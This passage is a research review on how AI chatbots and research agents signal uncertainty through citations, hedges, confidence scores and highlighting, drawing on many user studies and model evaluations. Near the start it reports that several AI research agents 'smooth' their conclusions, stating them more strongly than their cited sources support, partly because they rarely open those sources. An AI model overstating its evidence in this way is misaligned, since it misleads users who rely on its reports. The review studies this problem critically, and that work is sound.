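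The researchers tested seven AI systems. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider conclusions that score 3 or more materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judgements that a conclusion scored 3 or more, so the true shares may be lower.

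One cause seems to be that the agents rarely open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and otherwise relied on search excerpts, typically 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Qualifications deep in a paper would not appear in such excerpts. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share nearly as much.

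Neither Onweller and colleagues nor Singha Roy and colleagues compared cited claims with uncited ones. Citations could still be useful markers if, for example, sources supported half of the cited claims and good evidence existed for only a tenth of the uncited ones. To find out, auditors would also have to look for evidence for the uncited claims.

### What a missing citation means

A claim without a citation may be a guess, or it may be too familiar to need a source. Many writers wouldn't cite a source for the claim that phosphorus feeds algae. In the lake reply, the best-established claim and the most speculative one would then look equally unsupported.

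*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compares people's and language models' choices of which sentences need a citation, using a set of 6,000 sentences in eight categories. The models' choices differed from people's, partly because of the text the models were trained on. A reader who expects a source wherever a human writer would give one may therefore misinterpret a missing citation in AI-written text.

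Most readers probably won't look closely at which claims lack citations, since they seldom look at the citations that are there. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found that the rates of hovering over and clicking on references were below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

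The trust experiments don't test the second condition directly. Both Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people to rate whole answers, so their results can't show whether readers doubt an uncited sentence in an otherwise well-cited paragraph.

A chatbot could instead mark missing support openly, for instance with factuality indicators like those in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Li and Aral tried something similar, highlighting statements in green if the statements had valid references and in orange if they had found conflicting evidence. But they told participants that orange meant Google had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant.

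This highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points, whereas ordinary links had raised it by 0.09. Trust was lower still when people saw only the orange highlights. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the orange marks pointed to real conflicts in the evidence. But people may also have come to doubt the green statements, which we can't tell from their ratings of whole answers.

### A hedge next to a citation

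A hedge might help by prompting readers to open the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park for a November 2025 workshop, tested hedges and citations together. Six adults answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, some began with "I'm not sure", and each had a source that was either relevant or clearly unrelated. Participants could open the source with a button but could not search elsewhere.

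The researchers recorded how often participants adopted the chatbot's answer as their own. Each cell of the table covers 60 answers.

| Source | Adopted with hedge | Adopted without hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the answer | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Did not match | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge reduced adoption more when the source did not match. The hedge reduced the number of adopted answers by four with a matching source and by six with a mismatched one. A difference of two answers from a group of six people is far too little evidence to show that hedges make readers more sensitive to bad citations.

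The effect on checking was much larger. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. When they opened the source, they adopted about 58% of the answers that matched it and 16% of those that did not. This suggests that a hedge can prompt people to check an answer, which a citation then lets them do. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people also searched the internet more often when an answer had a hedge.

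The published figures imply, though, that when participants did not open the source, they adopted nearly all of the answers with mismatched sources but only about 62% of those with matching ones. The two rates should have been similar, because someone who hasn't opened a source has little way of knowing whether it matches. Sohn and colleagues also don't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so a participant who rejected a correct answer because its source was irrelevant would appear to have behaved well.

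Every answer in this pilot had a citation, so the pilot doesn't show how a hedge compares with a missing source. A larger study could compare citations and hedges properly by varying which claims have each and measuring readers' belief in every claim.

### Different kinds of support

Even an accurate citation doesn't tell readers how the source supports the claim. Sarkar and colleagues argue that calling claims either "supported" or "unsupported" hides differences readers need to know. They gave four commercial AI systems a short report on an invented company, Acme, and asked what its revenue was in the second quarter of 2025. The report said that "Total revenue reached $847.2 million".

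All four systems gave answers that would pass an ordinary check of whether the source supports them. One gave only the figure, another quoted it with the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth said that revenue was US$847.2 million, which sounds almost the same but assumes the user meant total revenue.

A *support relation* is the way a statement relates to its source. The table illustrates the main kinds using Acme. The deduction and induction examples are new, and the induction example assumes that the report shows steady growth.

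| Support relation | Statement | What the reader might question |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" | Whether the context changes the meaning |
| Paraphrase | Total revenue was over $847 million. | Whether the new wording is faithful |
| Deduction | Total revenue was less than $1 billion. | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Induction | Revenue will probably grow again next quarter. | Whether the past pattern will continue |
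| Inference resting on an assumption | Revenue was US$847.2 million. | Whether "revenue" means total revenue |

Sarkar and colleagues worry that a simple "supported" label could discourage readers from asking these questions. They propose an interface that would show the support relation for each statement, so that readers could focus on the statements that most need checking. In the lake example, it could mark the date of the bloom as a paraphrase of the county's records and the claim about fertiliser as an inference that assumes no sewer was leaking.

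Some statements need a link to a calculation instead of a passage. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a prototype in which users can click on a claim about a data set and see the analysis steps behind it. This lets readers check a deduction that no document states.

Sarkar and colleagues propose a hypothetical interface and have not tested whether readers would understand or use it. They also concede that the categories may be hard to apply. Almost any inference depends on an unstated assumption. Even the step from "the cat sat on the mat" to "an animal sat on the mat" assumes that a cat is an animal. If the system flagged every such assumption, readers would have trouble finding the ones that matter, such as the unchecked sewer. Very detailed categories could also be too hard for annotators to use consistently, and very abstract ones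 might not help readers.

Real answers often draw on several passages, some of which may disagree. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether the interface should show a disagreement as its own support relation, as a note about the evidence, or in the answer itself. Fields such as law and medicine also differ in what they allow people to conclude from evidence, so one set of categories may not suit them all.

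Support relations describe how a sentence relates to its source, but readers would also need to know how good the source is. An exact quotation from a neighbour's blog would accurately report what the neighbour thinks about the golf course, but the neighbour's claim would still be speculation.

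## Should marks apply to whole answers, claims or words?

Sarkar and colleagues propose that an AI system mark every statement with its support relation. A chatbot could also show a single mark for the whole answer, or shade individual words. The size of the unit a mark applies to is its *granularity*, and every size has drawbacks. A score of 60% for the whole lake reply takes a second to read, but it doesn't show the resident which claims to doubt, and neither does the closing caveat "Some of this is uncertain". A score for each sentence would show her, while a score for each word would give her 37 numbers to interpret in a three-sentence reply.

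Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, illustrate the trade-off with an AI-written sentence: "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The year should be 1903. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (uncertain), the whole sentence scores 0.52, which doesn't show that the date is the problem. Scoring each word gives meaningless values for "was" and "a" and makes "physicist" look moderately doubtful, although it is right. Scoring short phrases that each carry one piece of information works best here, giving 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

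Claims, or phrases of about that size, therefore seem the natural unit for marking speculation, because evidence can support a claim but not a single word such as "golf". But a typical answer in Zhang and colleagues' collection contained about 15 such phrases, so marking each one would give readers a lot of marks to read.

Combining the confidence levels of separate claims into one score can also mislead readers. If an answer makes 15 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A chatbot could correctly print "46%" above an answer in which nearly every claim is right, and a reader could easily think that half of the answer is wrong.

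### Where the scores come from

Systems usually use different methods to score answers, reasoning steps and words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested one common method for each in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026).

| Unit | How the researchers obtained the score | What readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | They asked the model to state a percentage along with its answer. | A bar, partly filled in red |
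| Reasoning step | They had the model split its answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, and state a percentage for each. They then adjusted the percentages with a published method. | A diagram linking the arguments to the main claim |
| Word | They calculated it from the probabilities the model used while writing. | Red shading, darker for less certain words |

The word scores need some explanation. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, and then choosing a token. For each word, the researchers averaged the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities (the *logprobs*) and calculated

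uncertainty = 1 − exp(average logprob)

Suppose a model writes "fertiliser" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their logarithms are −0.105 and −0.916, which average −0.511. Since exp(−0.511) is 0.6, the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.6, or 40%.

This score measures how predictable a word was, which depends on the wording as well as on the facts. If the model could equally well have written that fertiliser "caused", "triggered" or "fed" the bloom, each verb has a probability of about one third. Whichever one it writes will score about 67%, although the three sentences make much the same claim. Conversely, "course" is almost certain to follow "the new golf", so it will score close to zero even when the sentence is a guess.

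Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how often those answers fail to support a given claim. They then train a small add-on to predict that rate from a single answer. A claim should no longer look doubtful just because the model could have worded it differently, but a guess that the model repeats in every answer will still look certain.

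### Three levels in one experiment

Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 192 US residents, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs, and divided them equally among four groups. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the other three saw scores for the whole answer, reasoning steps or words. Everyone answered the same eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from the same AI answers, four of which were wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search the web.

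The table gives the researchers' estimates for each group. The d' values, which show how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Marks | Agreed with AI overall | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d' | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 4.25 | 65.7% |
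| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Only the word-level marks significantly changed agreement. They raised it by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so they mostly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI wrote. The slightly higher d' is not good evidence that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper's second set of agreement rates gives a d' of 0.97 with word-level marks and 0.99 with none.

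Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks of doubt reassure readers rather than making them agree less, perhaps because a few shaded words make the rest of the answer look reliable. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting and called it "visual noise".

The marks on whole answers and on reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers. This was probably an improvement, since every group rated its confidence at around 4 out of 5 but got only about two thirds of the questions right. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

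Marks on reasoning steps also reduced outside checking. People who saw these marks clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw none, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI's. But they did not agree with the AI's answer more often, so Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that studying the diagram replaced checking elsewhere.

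The drop in searching may be less harmful than it looks, because many of the skipped searches may have been unnecessary. The group with marks on reasoning steps searched on 33.9% of questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of those where it was right. The group without marks showed no significant difference in searching between right and wrong answers.

Highlighting also seems to have discouraged scrutiny in Li and Aral's experiment. People who saw Google's AI answers with green and orange highlights clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw them without highlights. They were also more distrustful of the answers and less willing to share them.

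None of the marks in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment significantly changed how many questions people got right. One reason may be that the model often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Another may be that checking does not always help. One participant described verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident in them, but got only half right.

### Was it the size of the mark or the display?

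Each level in this experiment had its own kind of score and its own display, so the results can't show whether the level, the score or the display made the difference. People may have checked less because the marks applied to reasoning steps, or because a diagram of arguments for and against an answer looks thorough. Word-level marks might have had a different effect if they had measured doubt about facts instead of predictability.

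Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level needs its own method in practice, and that forcing one method on all three would be unrealistic and put some levels at a disadvantage. They kept the answers identical and looked for obvious conflicts between the scores at different levels. That is a reasonable way to compare designs that a company might use, but it doesn't support a general rule such as "word-level marks increase agreement".

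A cleaner experiment would calculate one set of claim scores and use it to mark passages of different lengths. This seems feasible, at least for claims and whole answers. When Zhang and colleagues combined their phrase scores into one score per answer, the combined scores correlated at 0.84 with the uncertainty of the whole answer.

An early study of highlighting varied the size of the marks while keeping the display the same. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, together with a correct source paragraph. They marked the answer by word or by phrase, and in each case coloured everything, coloured only the doubtful parts or added numbers.

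All six versions raised trust in the AI system, from 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62, with no significant differences between them. Of the participants, 52.9% preferred marks on phrases and 26.9% preferred marks on words. But they rated only one answer, which the researchers had marked by hand, and did not use it to make a decision. The study shows what people liked when such marks were new, but it cannot show which size of mark helps them judge claims.

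### What readers think a score means

A score for a whole answer is the simplest mark to display, but people disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers interviewed eight AI users about designs for showing a chatbot's confidence. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

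A reader who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" has no reason to check anything, but one who takes it to mean that 15% of the answer is wrong will want to know which 15%. One participant suggested putting the parts that needed fact-checking in bold.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. In this group, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or reviewed the sources provided.

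In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot reply. The reply explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. Some saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence rating, a set of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The ratings appeared as a plain label, a more prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%).

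A high confidence rating raised the perceived accuracy of a reply slightly, to 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for a low rating. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong replies, and it was about as large as the effect of the reply being right. A confidence rating can therefore influence readers about as much as the content does, at least when they see a reply only once and can't easily judge it themselves.

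These ratings, like the randomly placed hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the results can't show whether accurate ratings help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The type of indicator also affected first impressions. Plain confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The differences were small, and replies with an indicator often did no better or worse than replies without one. Once the researchers revealed whether the reply was right, the differences disappeared and trust depended mainly on its correctness.

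The indicators may still have been useful. A confidence rating is a forecast of whether an answer will turn out to be right, so people need it before they can find out. The resident at the lake, for example, has to decide whether to protest before anyone has tested the water. But the finding suggests that even a well-designed indicator won't protect a chatbot's reputation for long if its answers turn out to be wrong.

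### Fewer marks, with advice on what to do

Mei and colleagues asked 12 readers to highlight doubtful text. The readers wanted to see first what was most worth checking, with more detail on request, rather than marks on everything. So the researchers built U-Lens, which marks words, sentences, longer passages and statements that seem to conflict, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting an item opens a card with an explanation of what might be wrong and a recommended action, such as searching the web, asking another model or leaving the question open.

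Eighteen people tried U-Lens on one long AI answer and a simpler design on another. The simpler design labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate and could check only five items in each answer.

| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
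| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |

U-Lens saved people time and led them to real errors, but it did not significantly change how often they judged items correctly. On these figures, about 97% of the items people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who called them all wrong would have beaten the participants' 72.5% accuracy.

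Both designs used the same model to score words, sentences and passages, so U-Lens's advantage probably came from how it presented the scores. But U-Lens combined smaller marks with a ranking, explanations and advice, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The advice may have had the least effect on which action people chose, because they followed the main recommendation in only 48% of their checks. More than half said the advice helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page.

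A short list of doubts is easy to use, but it works only if it includes the important ones. The main danger is that readers stop checking everything else. One participant said there was "no way" they would check a factual error in a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Another spent extra effort searching the unmarked text for problems the system had missed. Six participants worried that going from one marked item to the next broke up their reading and weakened their grasp of the whole answer.

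### Removing doubtful content instead of marking it

A system that can identify a doubtful claim could also leave it out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) notes that programmers in an earlier study were confused when an AI tool highlighted its own likely mistakes, and thought the tool should not have shown those mistakes at all.

To test this idea, Do and Geyer divided 148 employees of their company into five groups and had each person read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. Human annotators had judged 43% of the facts in the original biographies wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could consult a Wikipedia page. At the end, they rated their trust in the system.

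| Version | Example | Trust (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950. | 3.22 | 78% |
| Wrong parts highlighted | The same, with "Paris in 1950" in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| Correct parts highlighted | The same, with the rest of the sentence in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| Wrong parts removed | He studied architecture [..] | 3.87 | 86% |
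| Wrong parts made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s. | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the text significantly more when the wrong parts were removed or made vague than they did in the other three versions. They were also significantly better at judging statements than when the wrong parts were highlighted, but not significantly better than with the unmarked text. They did not find the shortened biographies significantly less complete, perhaps because they knew too little about the people described to notice what was missing.

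The comparison favoured removal because the researchers knew which facts were wrong. Every fact left in the shortened biographies was true, so readers had good reason to trust them. A real system would also delete true claims by mistake, and in the earlier scenario a model lost more than half of its valid answers this way.

But the highlighting was just as accurate, since it covered every wrong part, and readers of that version still made the most mistakes. Many of them apparently did not use the highlights as intended, which is a problem for any mark that relies on readers to discount what they have just read.

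Deleting false statements is also easier to justify than deleting speculation. The wrong year for a move to Paris is of no use to readers, but the guess about the golf course might be right and could help the county decide where to test the water. A vague version, such as "Most of it came from somewhere nearby", is more likely to be true but gives the county nothing to test. Unlike a hedge, it also doesn't show readers that the writer had a more specific idea and doubted it. Do and Geyer accept that vagueness is unsuitable where people need precise information, as in medicine.

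A visible gap at least shows readers that something is missing. Most of the six people who helped design the versions preferred "[..]" to both an unmarked deletion and a longer notice. Do and Geyer suggest also letting readers see the hidden text by moving the mouse over the answer. This would keep the guess about the golf course available, but many people would probably never see it, just as many readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment never used the mouse-over definitions.

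## Can AI systems put the marks in the right places?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which claims to mark. A chatbot has to make those decisions itself, and no format can make up for bad ones. Suppose it puts the golf course under the heading "Established" in the lake reply and phosphorus under "Speculation". Those headings would probably mislead the resident more than a misplaced "may" would, because they leave her less room for interpretation.

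A wrong mark can do more harm in a format that works better. Readers come closer to the intended probability when it appears in brackets beside the hedging word, so a wrong number there would presumably mislead more of them. Even confidence ratings unrelated to correctness influenced people who judged screenshots of chatbot replies.

### Do models use each hedge consistently?

Petridis and colleagues found that language models interpret most probability words roughly as people do. But a model that interprets "probably" correctly may still use it haphazardly. Or it might use the word in an unusual but consistent way, which readers could learn or software could translate. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use such words consistently.

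Much like Zhang and colleagues, they estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by having it answer the question several more times and counting the answers that contradicted the sentence. They then gave each hedge a value:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ extra answers)

value of a hedge = average confidence in the sentences that contain it

In an invented example, a model writes that fertiliser probably caused the bloom, and 5 of 20 further answers contradict this. Its confidence in the sentence is therefore 0.75. If its only other sentences with "probably" score 0.85 and 0.95, the value of "probably" is 0.85.

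Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models on 11 sets of questions, treating the absence of a hedge as a kind of hedge. They then measured how far each value was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Average error, same question set | Average error, different question set | Spread of hedge values |
|---|---|---|---|
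| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The models were fairly consistent within one set of questions, but the values often did not carry over to another set, where GPT-5's average error more than doubled. A reader who had learned from trivia questions how often GPT-5 is right when it says "probably" could badly misjudge how often it is right on another subject.

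The last column shows how much a model's hedges differ, measured as the standard deviation of the hedge values divided by their average. If the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0.90, a spread of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so readers would learn very little from whether the model wrote "possibly" or "probably". The low spread also makes the model's small errors less impressive, because the confidence behind a hedge is easy to predict when all hedges have about the same value. Liu and Cohan point out that confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so there were differences for the hedges to reflect, but the range doesn't show how many sentences were near the bottom.

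Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this agreement came from the sentences without hedges. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So for most models, whether a sentence had a hedge was a more dependable signal than which hedge it had.

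That suits a simple division into marked and unmarked claims better than a seven-step scale like the one in ICD 203. But the larger models' hedges formed several clusters of confidence, so a short scale may be feasible.

The hedges' values tended to be lower in wrong answers than in right ones, so the hedges also carried some information about correctness. Most of the mismatch with how people read the words came from phrases that, on average, accompanied high model confidence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may produce these phrases automatically, whatever their confidence in the particular sentence.

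The prompts asked for brief answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may not apply to long reports. Newer models may do better, but in this study, larger models used each hedge more consistently without distinguishing more sharply between hedges, so progress on one problem may not solve the other.

### Consistent answers without good evidence

Liu and Cohan's measure of confidence shares a weakness with Zhang and colleagues' scores: a guess that a model always repeats looks certain.

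For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers to 22 questions by hand, some on contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Their five criteria included transparency, which covers expressing uncertainty and distinguishing fact from opinion, and whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time.

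Many of the answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Someone who asks a question only once can't notice this, because a wrong answer can sound as confident as the right one given on another day. A chatbot could catch some of these cases by answering several times and comparing the results before it replied, though this would take more computation.

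Other errors would be harder to catch that way. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot gives the same outdated figure every day, a score based on repetition would present that figure as certain. Readers need a date or the words "in Scotland", which a hedge like "probably" doesn't supply. Full Fact's 22 questions, all chosen for a British audience, are enough to show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

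### Belief, knowledge and fact

A system that marks speculation and established fact also has to distinguish what people believe from what is true. It can be an established fact that your neighbour blames the golf course, even though the accusation is speculation.

Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with a set of questions called KaBLE. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier version of their work, includes tasks about plain facts, about what the user believes or knows, and about what other people believe. Each task has a version with true claims and a version with false ones. A user might write, "I believe the golf course opened in 1990. Do I believe the golf course opened in 1990?" The right answer is yes, even if the course opened in 2020.

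Models often failed to acknowledge the user's belief when it was false. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about what the user believed fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones. In these errors, whether the claim was true interfered with the answer about who held it.

A more charitable explanation is that the models might be correcting a false claim, as chatbots usually do to help people, instead of answering the odd question they received. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests this with 18 verbs, where KaBLE used only "believe", and compares instructions that require, allow or forbid fact-checking. As its title indicates, the models' performance depends on the phrasing. Marking would have the same problem if a chatbot labelled the golf-course claim differently depending on whether the resident "thinks", "suspects" or "knows" that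 the course is to blame. This is only a possibility, because neither set of tests asks models to label claims in their own answers.

### Training models to match their wording to their confidence

Researchers have tried to improve hedging with both training and prompts. To measure progress, they usually compare a model's confidence in each claim with how decisive the wording sounds. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the score for an answer as

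faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model's confidence in the three claims about the lake is 0.95, 0.75 and 0.30. The unmarked reply states all three fully decisively, so the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, and the reply's faithfulness is 0.67. If hedges lower the decisiveness of the last two claims to 0.7 and 0.4, faithfulness rises to 0.93.

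Researchers often use a large language model to judge how decisive each sentence sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a smaller, cheaper model for this task, trained partly on human ratings of hedged expressions.

If a model is confident in most of its claims, its answer can score well on faithfulness without any hedges. A common version of the measure therefore weights every level of confidence equally, so that a model that never hedges scores 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that state-of-the-art models score 0.5 to 0.7.

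Useless hedging can score well even on this version. Suppose a model gives every claim the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between confidence and decisiveness is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75. That is above the usual range for current models, yet the hedges would not help readers tell which claims to doubt. Higher faithfulness therefore indicates better discrimination only if the hedges also differ between strong and weak claims.

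With that reservation, training seems to help. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built a set of answers whose hedges matched a model's confidence, then trained the model on them. They report that the gap between wording and confidence shrank substantially while accuracy held up. A model trained this way can hedge as it writes, without first answering each question many times.

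Telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty also tends to bring its hedges, as people interpret them, closer to its confidence. But when Liu and Cohan gave four models such a prompt, the confidence behind different hedges became more alike. The spread of hedge values fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt may have improved the average match while making it harder to tell a model's stronger claims from its weaker ones.

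Neither approach gives a model better evidence, and a flatly stated error can still count as perfectly faithful to the model's confidence. Confidence also doesn't separate facts from inferences, since a model may be equally confident that phosphorus feeds algae and that fertiliser caused a particular algal bloom. To label the second claim as an inference, the model would also have to track where the claim came from.

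### What developers ask their models to do

The first version of the Model Spec, guidance that OpenAI (2024) published in May 2024 to shape its models' behaviour, included the default "Express uncertainty". It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggested that a model with no leads could say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", and that one with a decent but fallible guess could say "I think" or "It might be".

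This small hedging vocabulary has no numbers, and its few levels suit models that distinguish poorly between hedges. But the phrases describe the model's confidence rather than the existing evidence, so they would fit a half-remembered fact as well as a guess about the golf course.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises matters when a user builds speculation into the question. If the resident asks why the golf course polluted the lake, a carefully hedged explanation of golf-course drainage would still leave unmarked the main guess, that the course polluted the lake at all.

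In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

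In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, sounding neither more nor less sure than they are.

Neither company appears to require structural separation, such as putting speculation in its own section. Both describe what a model should convey and mostly let it choose the form. There is a reasonable case for this, because dividing every short reply into "Established" and "Speculation" sections would make a chatbot tiresome to use. OpenAI also lets businesses and users instruct the model within its rules, so someone who wants separate sections can ask for them.

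These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. A rule about hedging therefore can't show that a model has put a given "I think" in the right place.

### What readers make of unmarked claims

Even a system that places most of its marks correctly will miss some speculation. In an invented example, a long AI report makes 100 claims, 30 of them speculative. The system marks 18 of the speculative claims and, by mistake, 7 of the 70 sound ones.

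| | Speculative | Sound | Total | Speculative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 18 | 7 | 25 | 72% |
| Unmarked | 12 | 63 | 75 | 16% |
| All claims | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |

These marks are useful. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system's d' is about 1.53. Readers who treat marked claims as doubtful will be right nearly three times out of four. They can also trust an unmarked claim somewhat more, since the chance that it is speculative has fallen from 30% to 16%. But readers who treat every unmarked claim as established will accept 12 speculative claims, about one in every six unmarked claims.

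The same system would do worse on a more careful report. Suppose only 10 of 200 claims are speculative. If the rates stay the same, the system marks 6 of those and 19 of the 190 sound claims, so only 24% of the marked claims are speculative. A plain "Speculation" label would then usually be wrong, and readers would learn to ignore it or come to doubt many sound claims.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that when some items carry a warning, readers find the items without one more credible. A simple model explains why a rational reader would react this way. The reader doesn't know whether fact-checkers have examined an unmarked headline. As long as they might have, and would usually have flagged a false one, the lack of a warning is some evidence that the headline is true.

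In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Headlines | No warnings shown | Warnings on some headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
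| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

Both effects were small, and the increase for unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the drop for marked ones. The warnings still helped readers tell true headlines from false ones slightly better. Across all headlines, the credibility gap between true and false widened from 0.310 to about 0.334, because half of the false headlines became less credible and the true ones slightly more. Among unmarked headlines alone, the gap hardly changed.

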